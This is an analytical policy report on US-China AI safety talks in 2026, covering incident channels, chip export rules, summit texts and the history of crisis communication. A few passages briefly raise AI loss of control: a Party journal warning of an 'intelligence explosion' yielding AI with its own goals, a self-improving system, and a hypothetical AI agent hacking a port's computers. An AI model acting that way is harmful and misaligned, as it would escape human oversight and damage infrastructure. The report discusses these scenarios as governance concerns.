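A separate G20 statement from the same meeting encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which could cover the testing of frontier models. Otherwise the ministers wrote about "secure and trustworthy" AI without saying how to recognise it. Guests who wanted more included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who raised the need for international standards and oversight, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, who called for close international coordination, according to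 InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

The principles still allow a government to regulate frontier models if it believes they create dangers that no existing law covers. The leaders are unlikely to use the Miami summit to say so. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States had cut back the agenda.

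### What China could not get at APEC

China had the advantages of hosting APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies, in 2026. It proposed an APEC outcome on AI, and by November its officials had put forward a draft statement on AI and human well-being that addressed the risks of unsafe development, according to El Balad's *"أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

On 19 November the leaders adopted a weaker text, the Shenzhen Outlook. In it they only commended APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" on AI, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). They did list the malicious use of AI, along with data leaks and online fraud, among the risks that members should tackle, according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). They also adopted a statement on jobs and prosperity, whose title refers to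 "emerging technologies" and so avoids a choice between "AI" and "SI". None of this is binding, because APEC works by consensus and its undertakings are voluntary, as City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) noted.

Taiwan's delegation said the negotiators had argued over concepts and names, including "AI" and "SI", until close to the end. It cautioned against reading the disputes simply as a clash between the United States and China. Even so, if 21 economies struggle to agree on what to call the technology, they are unlikely to agree on which model behaviours count as dangerous.

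### Whether general language helps later

The main objection to all these forums is that their texts are too general to change anyone's conduct. Annalena Baerbock, who was president of the General Assembly, came close to conceding this in Geneva when she said that agreement among 193 states was "not only not easy, but this is also almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). As in the standards committees, negotiators who need wide consent tend to drop the specifics.

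Supporters reply that general language can still settle terms that two countries can use later. If both governments accepted a UN definition of a serious AI incident, for example, Bessent and He could copy it into the rules for their incident channel, and neither would have to adopt the other's wording. The Lima understanding on nuclear decisions is a partial precedent, because it resembled a sentence in the earlier Seoul summit text.

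The best evidence for this reply comes from the Brookings discussion, where unnamed participants said that Chinese AI law now contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports, and that Chinese officials are using them to track risks. The participants did not say which laws they meant. If they are right, international wording has already reached Chinese regulators without a treaty, but that wording came from experts, who did not need the consent of every government.

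The Geneva Centre for Security Policy is more hopeful. In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, it argues that the major powers' views are converging on the most catastrophic risks, citing China's published framework for frontier risks and American legislators' debates over thresholds and reporting rules. However, two governments can worry about the same dangers and still set different thresholds. Shared definitions would help with this, but the leaders' texts of 2026 do not provide them.

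The Brookings participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. On that view, the two countries would have to agree on terms between themselves, and the UN could then spread them to other countries.

The scientific panel could help avoid this problem because it can publish a definition without a vote by governments. Its next annual report will inform the New York session in May 2027. If the report included a few sentences on what counts as a serious incident, or as losing control of an AI agent, American and Chinese negotiators would have wording that neither side wrote. US officials may not want to cite a UN panel, but they could use its wording without naming the source.

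## The case for expecting little from any channel

Sceptics think the choice of channel matters little because neither government wants the limits that serious talks would have to produce. On 21 September 2026, three days before Trump and Xi held their summit in Washington, Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) expected "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best, as Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues reported in *AI Safety* (2026). As he expected, the two governments announced a dialogue and a line for reporting incidents. By early December they had published no rule on AI safety. Sceptics give several reasons to expect similarly little from future talks, some stronger than others.

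### Both governments expect to win

A country that thinks it is ahead has little reason to accept limits, and a rival that expects to catch up will refuse any that keep it behind. After the September summit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress.

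Beijing is just as suspicious of proposals to slow down. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said China's government saw them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. That suspicion is an obstacle even to rules that look fair, since stopping at the same level of capability would end China's chance to overtake, and slowing by the same amount would preserve the American lead.

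In May, when the talks were first announced, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, argued that China sees the American wish to talk as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. He still wants a narrow dialogue, but alongside tighter export controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", according to Domino Theory. The United States could then write the rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them.

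Anthropic took a similar position in a policy memo that month, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products to market and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Paul Triolo, the consultant who commented on the incident channel, replied that Anthropic had not explained why China would keep cooperating on safety while the United States worked to hold it back. McGuire's plan has the same gap, because it depends on China adopting American rules when it has the most reason to resent them.

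Some of the belief in a race comes from companies that profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology firms have cited Chinese competition since 2018 to argue against regulation and for military contracts. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the outlet. This history suggests that American attitudes could change, but in the short run politicians who sincerely believe in the race will act on that belief wherever it came from.

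### Whether talks buy China time

Other sceptics think Beijing benefits from the talks even if they produce nothing. Rush Doshi, who oversaw China policy in the Biden administration, said on 25 September that the AI dialogue was "thinner than expected". He thought Xi wanted to keep relations stable for the rest of Trump's term and use the time better than the United States did (Council on Foreign Relations, *Media Briefing*, 2026). James Lewis of CEPA said Xi also wanted to reassert China's status as a peer of the United States, and frequent summits help him do that.

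After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so, according to NDTV. On this account, good relations help Beijing by delaying American restrictions while Chinese companies develop their own chips. Those companies are making some progress. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported in December that Alibaba was training the next version of its Qwen model on chips it designed itself.

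The summits did not stop new American restrictions. A rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and has reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but told reporters that it would not change Washington's choice to compete. If China was using the summits to delay restrictions, it may have gained some months.

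Doshi was also describing the whole relationship, including trade, Taiwan and the state visit. The AI dialogue is a small part of it and can account for very little of the time China gained. Cancelling the dialogue would leave the summits and the trade truce in place.

### Chips, tariffs and the safety talks

The argument that applies most directly to the economic channel is about issue linkage. If the same officials handle tariffs and AI, Beijing can ask for chips in return for promises on safety. Domino Theory reported that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, since the controls did not prevent China from building powerful AI. *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, argues instead that the two governments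 can trade tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both see it as decisive for their relative power. According to the article, chip controls were not on the agenda in September.

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of whether anyone has made such a bargain.

#### The H200 licences

In January the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. In return, it required a 25% tariff, Caputo and Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). The United States therefore traded access to chips for money, four months before the Beijing summit where the two countries agreed to talk about AI.

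The arrangement did not last the year. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. When reporters asked whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced chips, a foreign ministry spokesman referred them to the ministry's earlier criticism of American export controls.

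#### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

American officials spent much of the year arguing over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump approved action against such diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. They said Lutnick warned at the November meeting that the controls would "start a trade war with China". His department denied one of the claims, that Bessent had confronted him, and would not immediately comment on the others.

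Bessent confirmed the disagreement on 13 November, when he told CNBC that he was frustrated and that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). He added that Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, although the administration had cleared the more advanced H200 in January.

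The split is well documented, but the account of Lutnick's motives rests on anonymous officials, some of whom probably opposed him in the argument. If their account is accurate, he wanted to protect the trade relationship, and nobody in the room mentioned protecting the AI dialogue.

#### The November rule

BIS (2026), the Commerce office in charge of export controls, confirmed in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council produced the chip rule of 16 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre starts renting them out in this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced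 Computing* (2026). The rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes Chen Hong of East China Normal University blaming the rule on domestic political pressure and struggles between departments. That fits the timing, since Commerce acted only after the Megaspeed affair had become a scandal in Washington.

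China's commerce ministry said the rule went against the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry threatened to withdraw from the AI dialogue or even mentioned it. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might now affect the AI talks, but this was the reporters' own expectation and they cited no official.

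#### What was traded for what

No public evidence shows that either government exchanged anything on AI safety for chips, tariffs or the truce. American officials allowed access to H200 chips in return for a tariff, and at least one of them reportedly held back further controls to avoid a trade war. The truce covers tariffs and rare earths. Private bargains may leave no public trace, so this does not settle the matter. But China's access to chips was worse in December than in January, which counts against the claim that it has already used the safety talks to improve that access.

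Bessent's conduct also counts against the linkage argument. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department wrote a rule that angered Beijing three days before the presidents met. The rule was an odd move if he was saving chip controls to trade for Chinese promises on AI. He could have been creating something to bargain with later, although nothing he has said supports that reading.

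The danger of linkage is greater in the coming weeks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and public comment on the chip rule closes on 19 January, so negotiators will be discussing the truce while the rule is still open to revision. Trump left room to change course on the day the rule came out, saying that he understood "both sides" of the chip dispute and would make a decision, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Beijing also has something to offer or withhold, because its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November.

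Officials who handle both trade and AI will find the two hardest to separate when they negotiate over distillation, the use of one AI model's outputs to train another. Allison noted that Bessent accuses Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property this way, and according to Trivium China, Beijing has begun to argue that banning the practice would be unfair trade. A rule on distillation would therefore be both a trade concession and an AI rule.

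### How little Washington can offer

The sceptics also doubt that the Trump administration could make a serious offer, because it resists regulating AI at home. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing rules into law would mean losing the race to China, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American, CBS News reported. Some advocates of AI safety had hoped the Washington summit would bring closer scrutiny of models or even a slower pace, according to Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump’s meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn’t—achieved* (2026), but it brought neither.

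An American negotiator cannot easily promise that the country's laboratories will test their models in a particular way if no law requires it. Chinese officials may also wonder which American position to believe. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations was surprised that Trump and his science adviser Michael Kratsios hardened their language on AI at the UN in September, just after Bessent sounded more open to work on safety.

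This is a strong argument against expecting joint limits on frontier models. It has less force against smaller agreements, since the US government can warn Beijing of an accident, or keep humans in charge of its own weapons, without regulating any company. Trump's vague talk of joint guardrails after Shenzhen also suggests that his position has moved since September.

### The debate in Congress and among analysts

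Few people who have taken a public position oppose all talks. Semafor asked three senators about the plan in May, and their answers did not follow party lines. The table lists their answers alongside the analysts' positions.

| Who | Talk to Beijing about AI risk? | Main condition or worry |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Very wary; sees no path for now | China may be untrustworthy and steal intellectual property |
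| Senator Andy Kim, Democrat | Open to it | Wants to know the details first |
| Senator James Lankford, Republican | Yes | Wants some kind of international agreement on limits |
| Chris McGuire | Yes, on a narrow agenda | Tighter chip controls at the same time |
| Sebastian Mallaby | Yes | Washington should consider offering looser chip controls |

McGuire and Mallaby want opposite things from the same dialogue, and Congress is making Mallaby's version harder to achieve. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Democrats have demanded that Lutnick preserve his records on Nvidia exports, Republican committee chairmen have asked company and government officials to testify, and Lutnick has agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Those committees would immediately examine any relaxation of chip controls in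 return for Chinese promises on safety, so the promises would have to be very specific to withstand questioning.

### Why supporters would talk anyway

Supporters reply that rivals can agree to prevent accidents while competing over everything else, as the two navies did in 2014 and as Biden and Xi did on nuclear decisions in 2024. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, builds on the second example in his *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with the help of an AI model. The proposal would limit the talks to dangers that threaten both countries and that neither can fully guard against alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered disease. Bessent and He would lead quarterly meetings, and Kratsios's office would coordinate much of the technical work, though Bishop doubts that the politics will allow the plan.

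Elly Rostoum of CEPA points to a less encouraging precedent, the mid-2010s agreement between the two countries to stop hacking each other. She thinks that whatever force it once had is "pretty much gone now". It required each government to give up something useful, whereas the naval rules protect each side's own crews. An agreement to report AI accidents would fall somewhere between the two. Both countries would gain from early warnings, but the one giving the warning would have to admit a failure and might reveal what its systems can do. Trivium China's experts think that after a serious AI incident China would respond as it did to Covid-19, by withholding information.

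Emily Otto, also of CEPA, sees common ground in the fear of losing control of AI, because either government would try frantically to stop a system that was improving itself in a dangerous direction. Her argument has some support from the Chinese side. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers thought the article expressed the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Still, Chinese officials can now raise the subject without going beyond what the Party has published.

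The talks could be worth holding even if they never produce a commitment. Former American officials argue in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An American who hears which kinds of failure Chinese testers ask about most will know more about what worries Beijing. Chinese officials will learn the same about Washington, which is part of what troubles Blumenthal. But each side decides what to tell the other, and Washington gives up far less by talking than by granting a chip licence.

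## Whether the channels keep working when relations break down

One argument for leaving the AI dialogue with finance officials is that trade talks survive crises and military talks do not. Recent history supports the claim about military talks, since Beijing cut most military contact with Washington in August 2022 and did not agree to restore it for 15 months. The claim about trade talks is weaker, because trade has had its own crises.

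The visit to Taiwan and the balloon crisis share a row in the table because the balloon appeared while the earlier suspension was still in force. The disputes of 2025 are also grouped in one row because a single truce ended them.

| Shock | Military contact | Economic contact | What the presidents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022; Chinese balloon over the US, February 2023 | Most talks stopped; agreement to resume after 15 months | Regulators signed an agreement on audit inspections in August 2022 | Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart military talks |
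| Arms sales to Taiwan, autumn 2024 | China refused a defence ministers' meeting in November | China banned some mineral exports to the US in December, over chip controls | Biden and Xi met in Lima days before the refusal |
| Tariffs and rare earths, April–October 2025 | Defence ministers met in Malaysia in October | Tariffs rose; China restricted exports in April and again in October | Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan |
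| Arms packages for Taiwan, December 2025–August 2026 | China held up a senior Pentagon visit; lower-level meetings went ahead | Continued; two new boards chartered in May | Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May |
| US chip rule, 16 November 2026 | Continued; maritime talks began two days later | Continued; farm talks began a week later | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later |

Disputes over Taiwan have mostly interrupted military contact, while disputes over tariffs and technology have mostly hit trade. This weakens the case for the economic channel, where the AI dialogue takes place, because chips are the part of AI the two governments quarrel over most.

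### The long suspension

Pelosi was Speaker of the US House of Representatives when she visited Taiwan, a self-governing island that China considers part of its territory. Beijing responded by ending most military talks, but US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin still spoke with China's defence minister late that year, according to *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024). The next such conversation took place on 16 April 2024.

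The Chinese balloon was one reason for the long gap in defence talks. Another was a quarrel over General Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister while under American sanctions for his earlier role in buying Russian weapons. China said Li would not talk to US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin until Washington lifted the sanctions. The two men attended the same conference in Singapore in 2023 but only shook hands.

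In autumn 2023 Pentagon officials accused Chinese forces of "reckless" behaviour, including flying a jet within feet of an American bomber. American officials said the unsafe behaviour around US forces stopped after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco that November. The presidents' agreement seems to have produced both this restraint and the restored military talks, most of which had not yet taken place when the behaviour stopped. The restraint was narrow, because Chinese forces kept firing water cannons at Philippine supply boats.

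Military contact resumed in stages. The two countries' top officers spoke first, defence policy officials met in January 2024, and working-level officers responsible for operations in the Pacific met in early April. The defence ministers' call came last, five months after the presidents had agreed to resume contact. A suspended AI channel might return just as slowly, and an accident could easily happen in the meantime.

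Beijing also suspended a hotline in August 2022. The two governments agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News. That could mean that there were few emergencies or that officials did not trust the line. The governments have had less trouble agreeing to set up channels than making sure that someone will answer them. Hegseth and Dong Jun, his Chinese counterpart, agreed in October 2025 to set up channels between the armed forces, and a year later their officials were discussing "additional" channels.

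### Why Beijing stops talking and Washington objects

China's position follows from its claim to Taiwan. If the island is Chinese territory, an American arms sale is a foreign power arming part of China against its own government. Continuing friendly military visits afterwards would suggest that Beijing accepts the sale. In May 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China's opposition to the sales "consistent and clear" and urged Washington to honour its commitments (Gokce, 2026, *US plans to send high-level security delegation to China*). On this view the United States has already broken an understanding, and cancelling a meeting is a restrained reply because it hurts nobody and Beijing can reverse it in a day.

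A Chinese planner could also see a strategic reason to keep an emergency line unreliable. A reliable line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which makes it easier for Washington to keep sending them. If Beijing wants fewer patrols, it has some reason to leave the Americans worried about accidents.

American officials see the talks mainly as a safeguard. According to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024), they admit that the meetings themselves achieve little but argue that the world's two most powerful militaries should speak regularly. The talks are most needed when relations are worst, which is also when China is most likely to withdraw from them. Beijing gains more by refusing to talk when Washington seems anxious to continue. American officials appeared to understand this in April 2024, when one said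 of the restored talks, "We're not offering anything in return."

The Chinese government accepts that military talks help prevent accidents. In November 2026 its defence ministry said it valued strategic communication with the US military and that the crisis working group had discussed how to avoid miscalculation, according to Xinhua. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that an unintended incident between the two forces could have wider security implications. Even so, Beijing has been willing to give up some safety to make a point about Taiwan.

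### Smaller penalties since 2024

China has not repeated the broad suspension of 2022. In November 2024 it refused a meeting between Austin and Dong at a defence summit in Laos, citing arms sales to Taiwan. A senior American official doubted this was the real reason and could not say whether a wider pause would follow. Biden, who had just met Xi in Lima, had said military leaders were talking regularly at several levels.

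The refusal came within days of the Lima understanding that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents can evidently agree on a principle for military AI while their defence ministers are not meeting, but they would struggle to turn it into procedures without those meetings.

The longest dispute since then has been over a visit to Beijing by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. China cancelled talks on a possible trip after Washington announced a record $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025. In May 2026 it signalled that it could not approve a summer visit until Trump decided on a further $14 billion package, according to Mint's *China blocks Pentagon official's Beijing visit over $14 billion US arms package*, which relied on a Financial Times report.

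Analysts disagreed about how much Beijing hoped to gain. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected Beijing to use visits by Colby or Hegseth as leverage to delay, divide or shrink the package. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, thought Beijing mainly wanted to keep a big sale from embarrassing Xi before his state visit in September. Trump said he was holding the weapons back and called them a "very good negotiating chip".

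Issue linkage is easier to find in the defence channel than in the AI dialogue. Beijing openly objected to US arms sales to Taiwan and reportedly tied a military visit to one of them. A defence-led AI dialogue would be exposed to the same treatment whenever Washington sold arms to Taiwan.

Even so, Beijing limited the penalty. Hegseth had just accompanied Trump to Beijing, the first visit by an American defence secretary since 2018, and officers from both countries held their maritime meeting in Hawaii a week after the reports about Colby. Colby's trip was still held up in August. Sing Tao Daily attributed the delay to Beijing's anger over the previous year's arms sale, but also to disagreements about the arrangements and doubts inside the Pentagon about whether he should go. Within weeks, the Chinese commander responsible for the Taiwan Strait met his American counterpart in Canada.

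In these cases China withheld prestigious visits but let working meetings continue. If it keeps doing this, an AI incident line run by duty officers would be more likely to stay open than one that needs a minister's approval for each message. But none of the 2026 disputes was as severe as the one over Pelosi's visit, so it is too early to assume that working meetings would survive another crisis that serious.

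### How economic contact breaks

Trade officials have less need to punish each other by cancelling meetings, because they can restrict trade instead. China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, and broadened the controls in October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The controls helped push Washington into retreat, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) noted. Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October, and China suspended the additional controls in November.

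In a breakdown of this kind, officials can still meet, but the dispute can take up their whole agenda. If the AI dialogue had existed in October 2025, Bessent and He could have put it on their agenda, but they would have had little time for test methods with factories short of materials and a presidential meeting a few weeks away. The pressure to restore trade would still have brought them back to talks, which is the main strength of the economic channel. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that without talks the two sides would not have extended the tariff truce to January 2027.

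The truce depends partly on a bargain that neither government has published. Washington refrains from new technology restrictions, and China lets critical minerals flow to the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Both sides were already unhappy with the bargain when He spoke to Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer by video on 6 November 2026. The Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The Business Times reported that the Americans complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in too small a volume, a complaint Xinhua left out. Washington issued the chip rule ten days after the call.

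Chip disputes have damaged trade before. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. The truce suspended the ban but did not abolish it.

### The chip rule as a test

The November 2026 rule was a serious shock because it threatened two sources of China's advanced computing power. Before the rule, rented foreign data centres were expected to supply nearly a third of that power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan".

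Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension to 27 January. It announced the extension on 24 November, the second day of farm trade talks in Beijing (Anews, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 aircraft from Boeing, the manufacturer's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017.

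Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, explained the restraint in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, saying Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was showing some patience while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China still had many options. Xi also has domestic reasons to keep relations calm, since he faces a major party congress in 2027. The day before the extension, after lobbying by Trump, Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, as chief executive. Hindustan Times found no evidence that this was connected to China's gestures, and Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension anyway.

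These explanations are mostly specific to the people and politics of one month. Xi could deal with a president who enjoys their summits and an administration divided over the rule. After the congress, or with a different American president, Beijing might respond to the same rule by letting the minerals ban return. The episode is good evidence that economic contact can survive a dispute over chips, but weaker evidence that it usually will.

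Military contact also continued. The maritime talks in Shanghai opened two days after the rule, apparently on schedule, and overlapped with the presidents' meeting. The evidence from November 2026 alone does not suggest that the economic channel was sturdier than the military one.

On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners that it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% tariff on China. China's commerce ministry responded the next day by asking to return to dialogue and warning that it might act, VOA reported. If the AI dialogue met as planned on the 27th, the officials kept discussing AI through two economic disputes in a fortnight.

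Chip controls were not on the September agenda, as Stanciuc (2026) also noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and their absence may have protected the AI dialogue somewhat. The two sides can discuss an alert system without first settling who may buy which chips. This depends on the same few negotiators keeping the subjects apart, which would be hardest if an incident involved a model that Chinese engineers had trained on restricted American chips.

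### What a handful of cases can show

The five cases in the table are too few to establish a firm rule, and they overlap. The balloon, the sanctions on Li and the anger over Taiwan all kept the defence ministers from speaking in 2023, and nobody knows how long any one of them would have done so alone. A single audit agreement also does not prove that all economic contact continued normally after Pelosi's visit. The disputes also differed too much for a fair comparison of the two channels, since a tariff can ruin an exporter but does not bring armed ships close together.

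The public record is also more likely to show that military talks have stopped than that they have continued. When Beijing suspends talks to show displeasure, it has to announce the suspension or let reporters learn of it for the protest to have any effect. Officials who keep talking during a dispute often prefer not to disclose it, especially if their own side would call them weak. The two militaries may therefore have been in touch more often than the table suggests. But a channel that both governments describe as open may be useless if the person at the other end has no permission to speak.

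No AI channel has yet faced a crisis of either kind. The chip rule tested whether officials would keep their appointments, which is much easier than answering an alarm about a system failure while the two governments are accusing each other of bad faith. The best test would be use of the incident channel during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers in the week that Trump approved the $14 billion arms package. Washington would have to admit the failure at an embarrassing moment, and Beijing would have to decide whether to reply. A useful reply within hours would be better evidence of durability than any number of meetings in calm weeks. If Beijing left the message unanswered until the arms dispute was over, the incident channel would have the same weakness as the military hotline.

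## Whether cooperation in finance or standards carries over to AI safety

An economic channel that stays open in a crisis helps with AI safety only if cooperation on trade or finance makes agreement on AI easier. Political scientists have argued since the 1940s over whether cooperation spreads this way. The United States and China have tried enough joint projects to test the idea, and most of the results were limited to the field where the project began.

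### From railways to experts

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, set out a hopeful theory of how cooperation spreads, known as functionalism, in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He doubted that governments would ever agree to a world federation, so he wanted them to start by giving each practical job that crosses borders, such as shipping or railways, to a body designed for it. He expected that as people came to depend on many such bodies, political authority would follow the practical work and war would become harder to start.

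In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas looked for the mechanism by which cooperation in one area spreads to another. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had put those two industries under a common authority. Steelmakers who sold across a border soon cared about freight rates on the other side, so the common market in steel gave them a reason to lobby for common transport rules. Haas called this process spillover. It depended on businesses, unions and officials who wanted more of the benefits they already had.

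Haas became less confident within a decade. In 1965 French President Charles de Gaulle began a boycott of the European Community's ministerial meetings that lasted about half a year. Haas conceded that a leader with strong national aims could stop the process, because cooperation that rests on convenience is easily abandoned when it no longer suits a government. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), he argued that governments now faced problems too interconnected for one fixed group of countries to handle, so they improvised.

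Washington and Beijing lack most of the conditions that made spillover work in Europe. They have no common authority seeking new powers, and few companies lose money when the two governments fail to agree on an AI test. Both governments also have leaders with strong national aims.

Peter Haas, Ernst's son, focused on specialists rather than industries in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). Leaders ask experts about problems they do not understand. If experts in several countries agree on what causes a problem and what counts as evidence, their governments may adopt compatible policies without much bargaining. But this requires the experts to hold official posts or have regular access to people who do.

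### What each route would leave behind

Carry-over from finance or standards to AI could take four routes.

| Route | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Personal trust | Negotiators who kept their word on one subject believe each other on another | The same people in both talks, and trouble when one of them leaves |
| Reusable procedures | Officials copy a contact list, exercise or inspection plan | A later arrangement with the same parts as the earlier one |
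| Shared technical terms | A definition agreed for one purpose serves another | The same wording in both texts |
| Issue linkage | One side pays for an agreement, or threatens a loss without it | A threat or concession in one field, timed with movement in the other |

Two kinds of talks may start together because leaders want better relations, so timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. In September 2023, for example, the US and China set up working groups on finance and the economy. Lau and Delaney reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the groups would be the first tangible result of commitments Biden and Xi had made the year before. Their sources said the two sides were also preparing a dialogue on arms control and AI. The finance groups could not have caused AI talks that officials were already planning when the groups began.

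### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

The 2022 audit agreement is the clearest case of China granting Americans access it had long refused. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit created by Congress, inspects the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections for more than a decade, partly by invoking "state secrets" laws (DLA Piper, 2022).

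Congress increased the pressure to allow full inspections in 2020 by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that it could not fully inspect Chinese auditors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, would ban trading in the shares of the companies they audited. The board made its first such finding in 2021. It reported that over the previous 13 months, 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed audit reports for 191 companies together worth about $1.9 trillion.

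Beijing began to give way the next spring. In early April China's securities regulator withdrew its rule that on-site inspections be conducted mainly by Chinese agencies, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August, weeks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the agreement's three provisions: American inspectors would choose the firms and audits without consulting Beijing, see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and question anyone involved in the audits.

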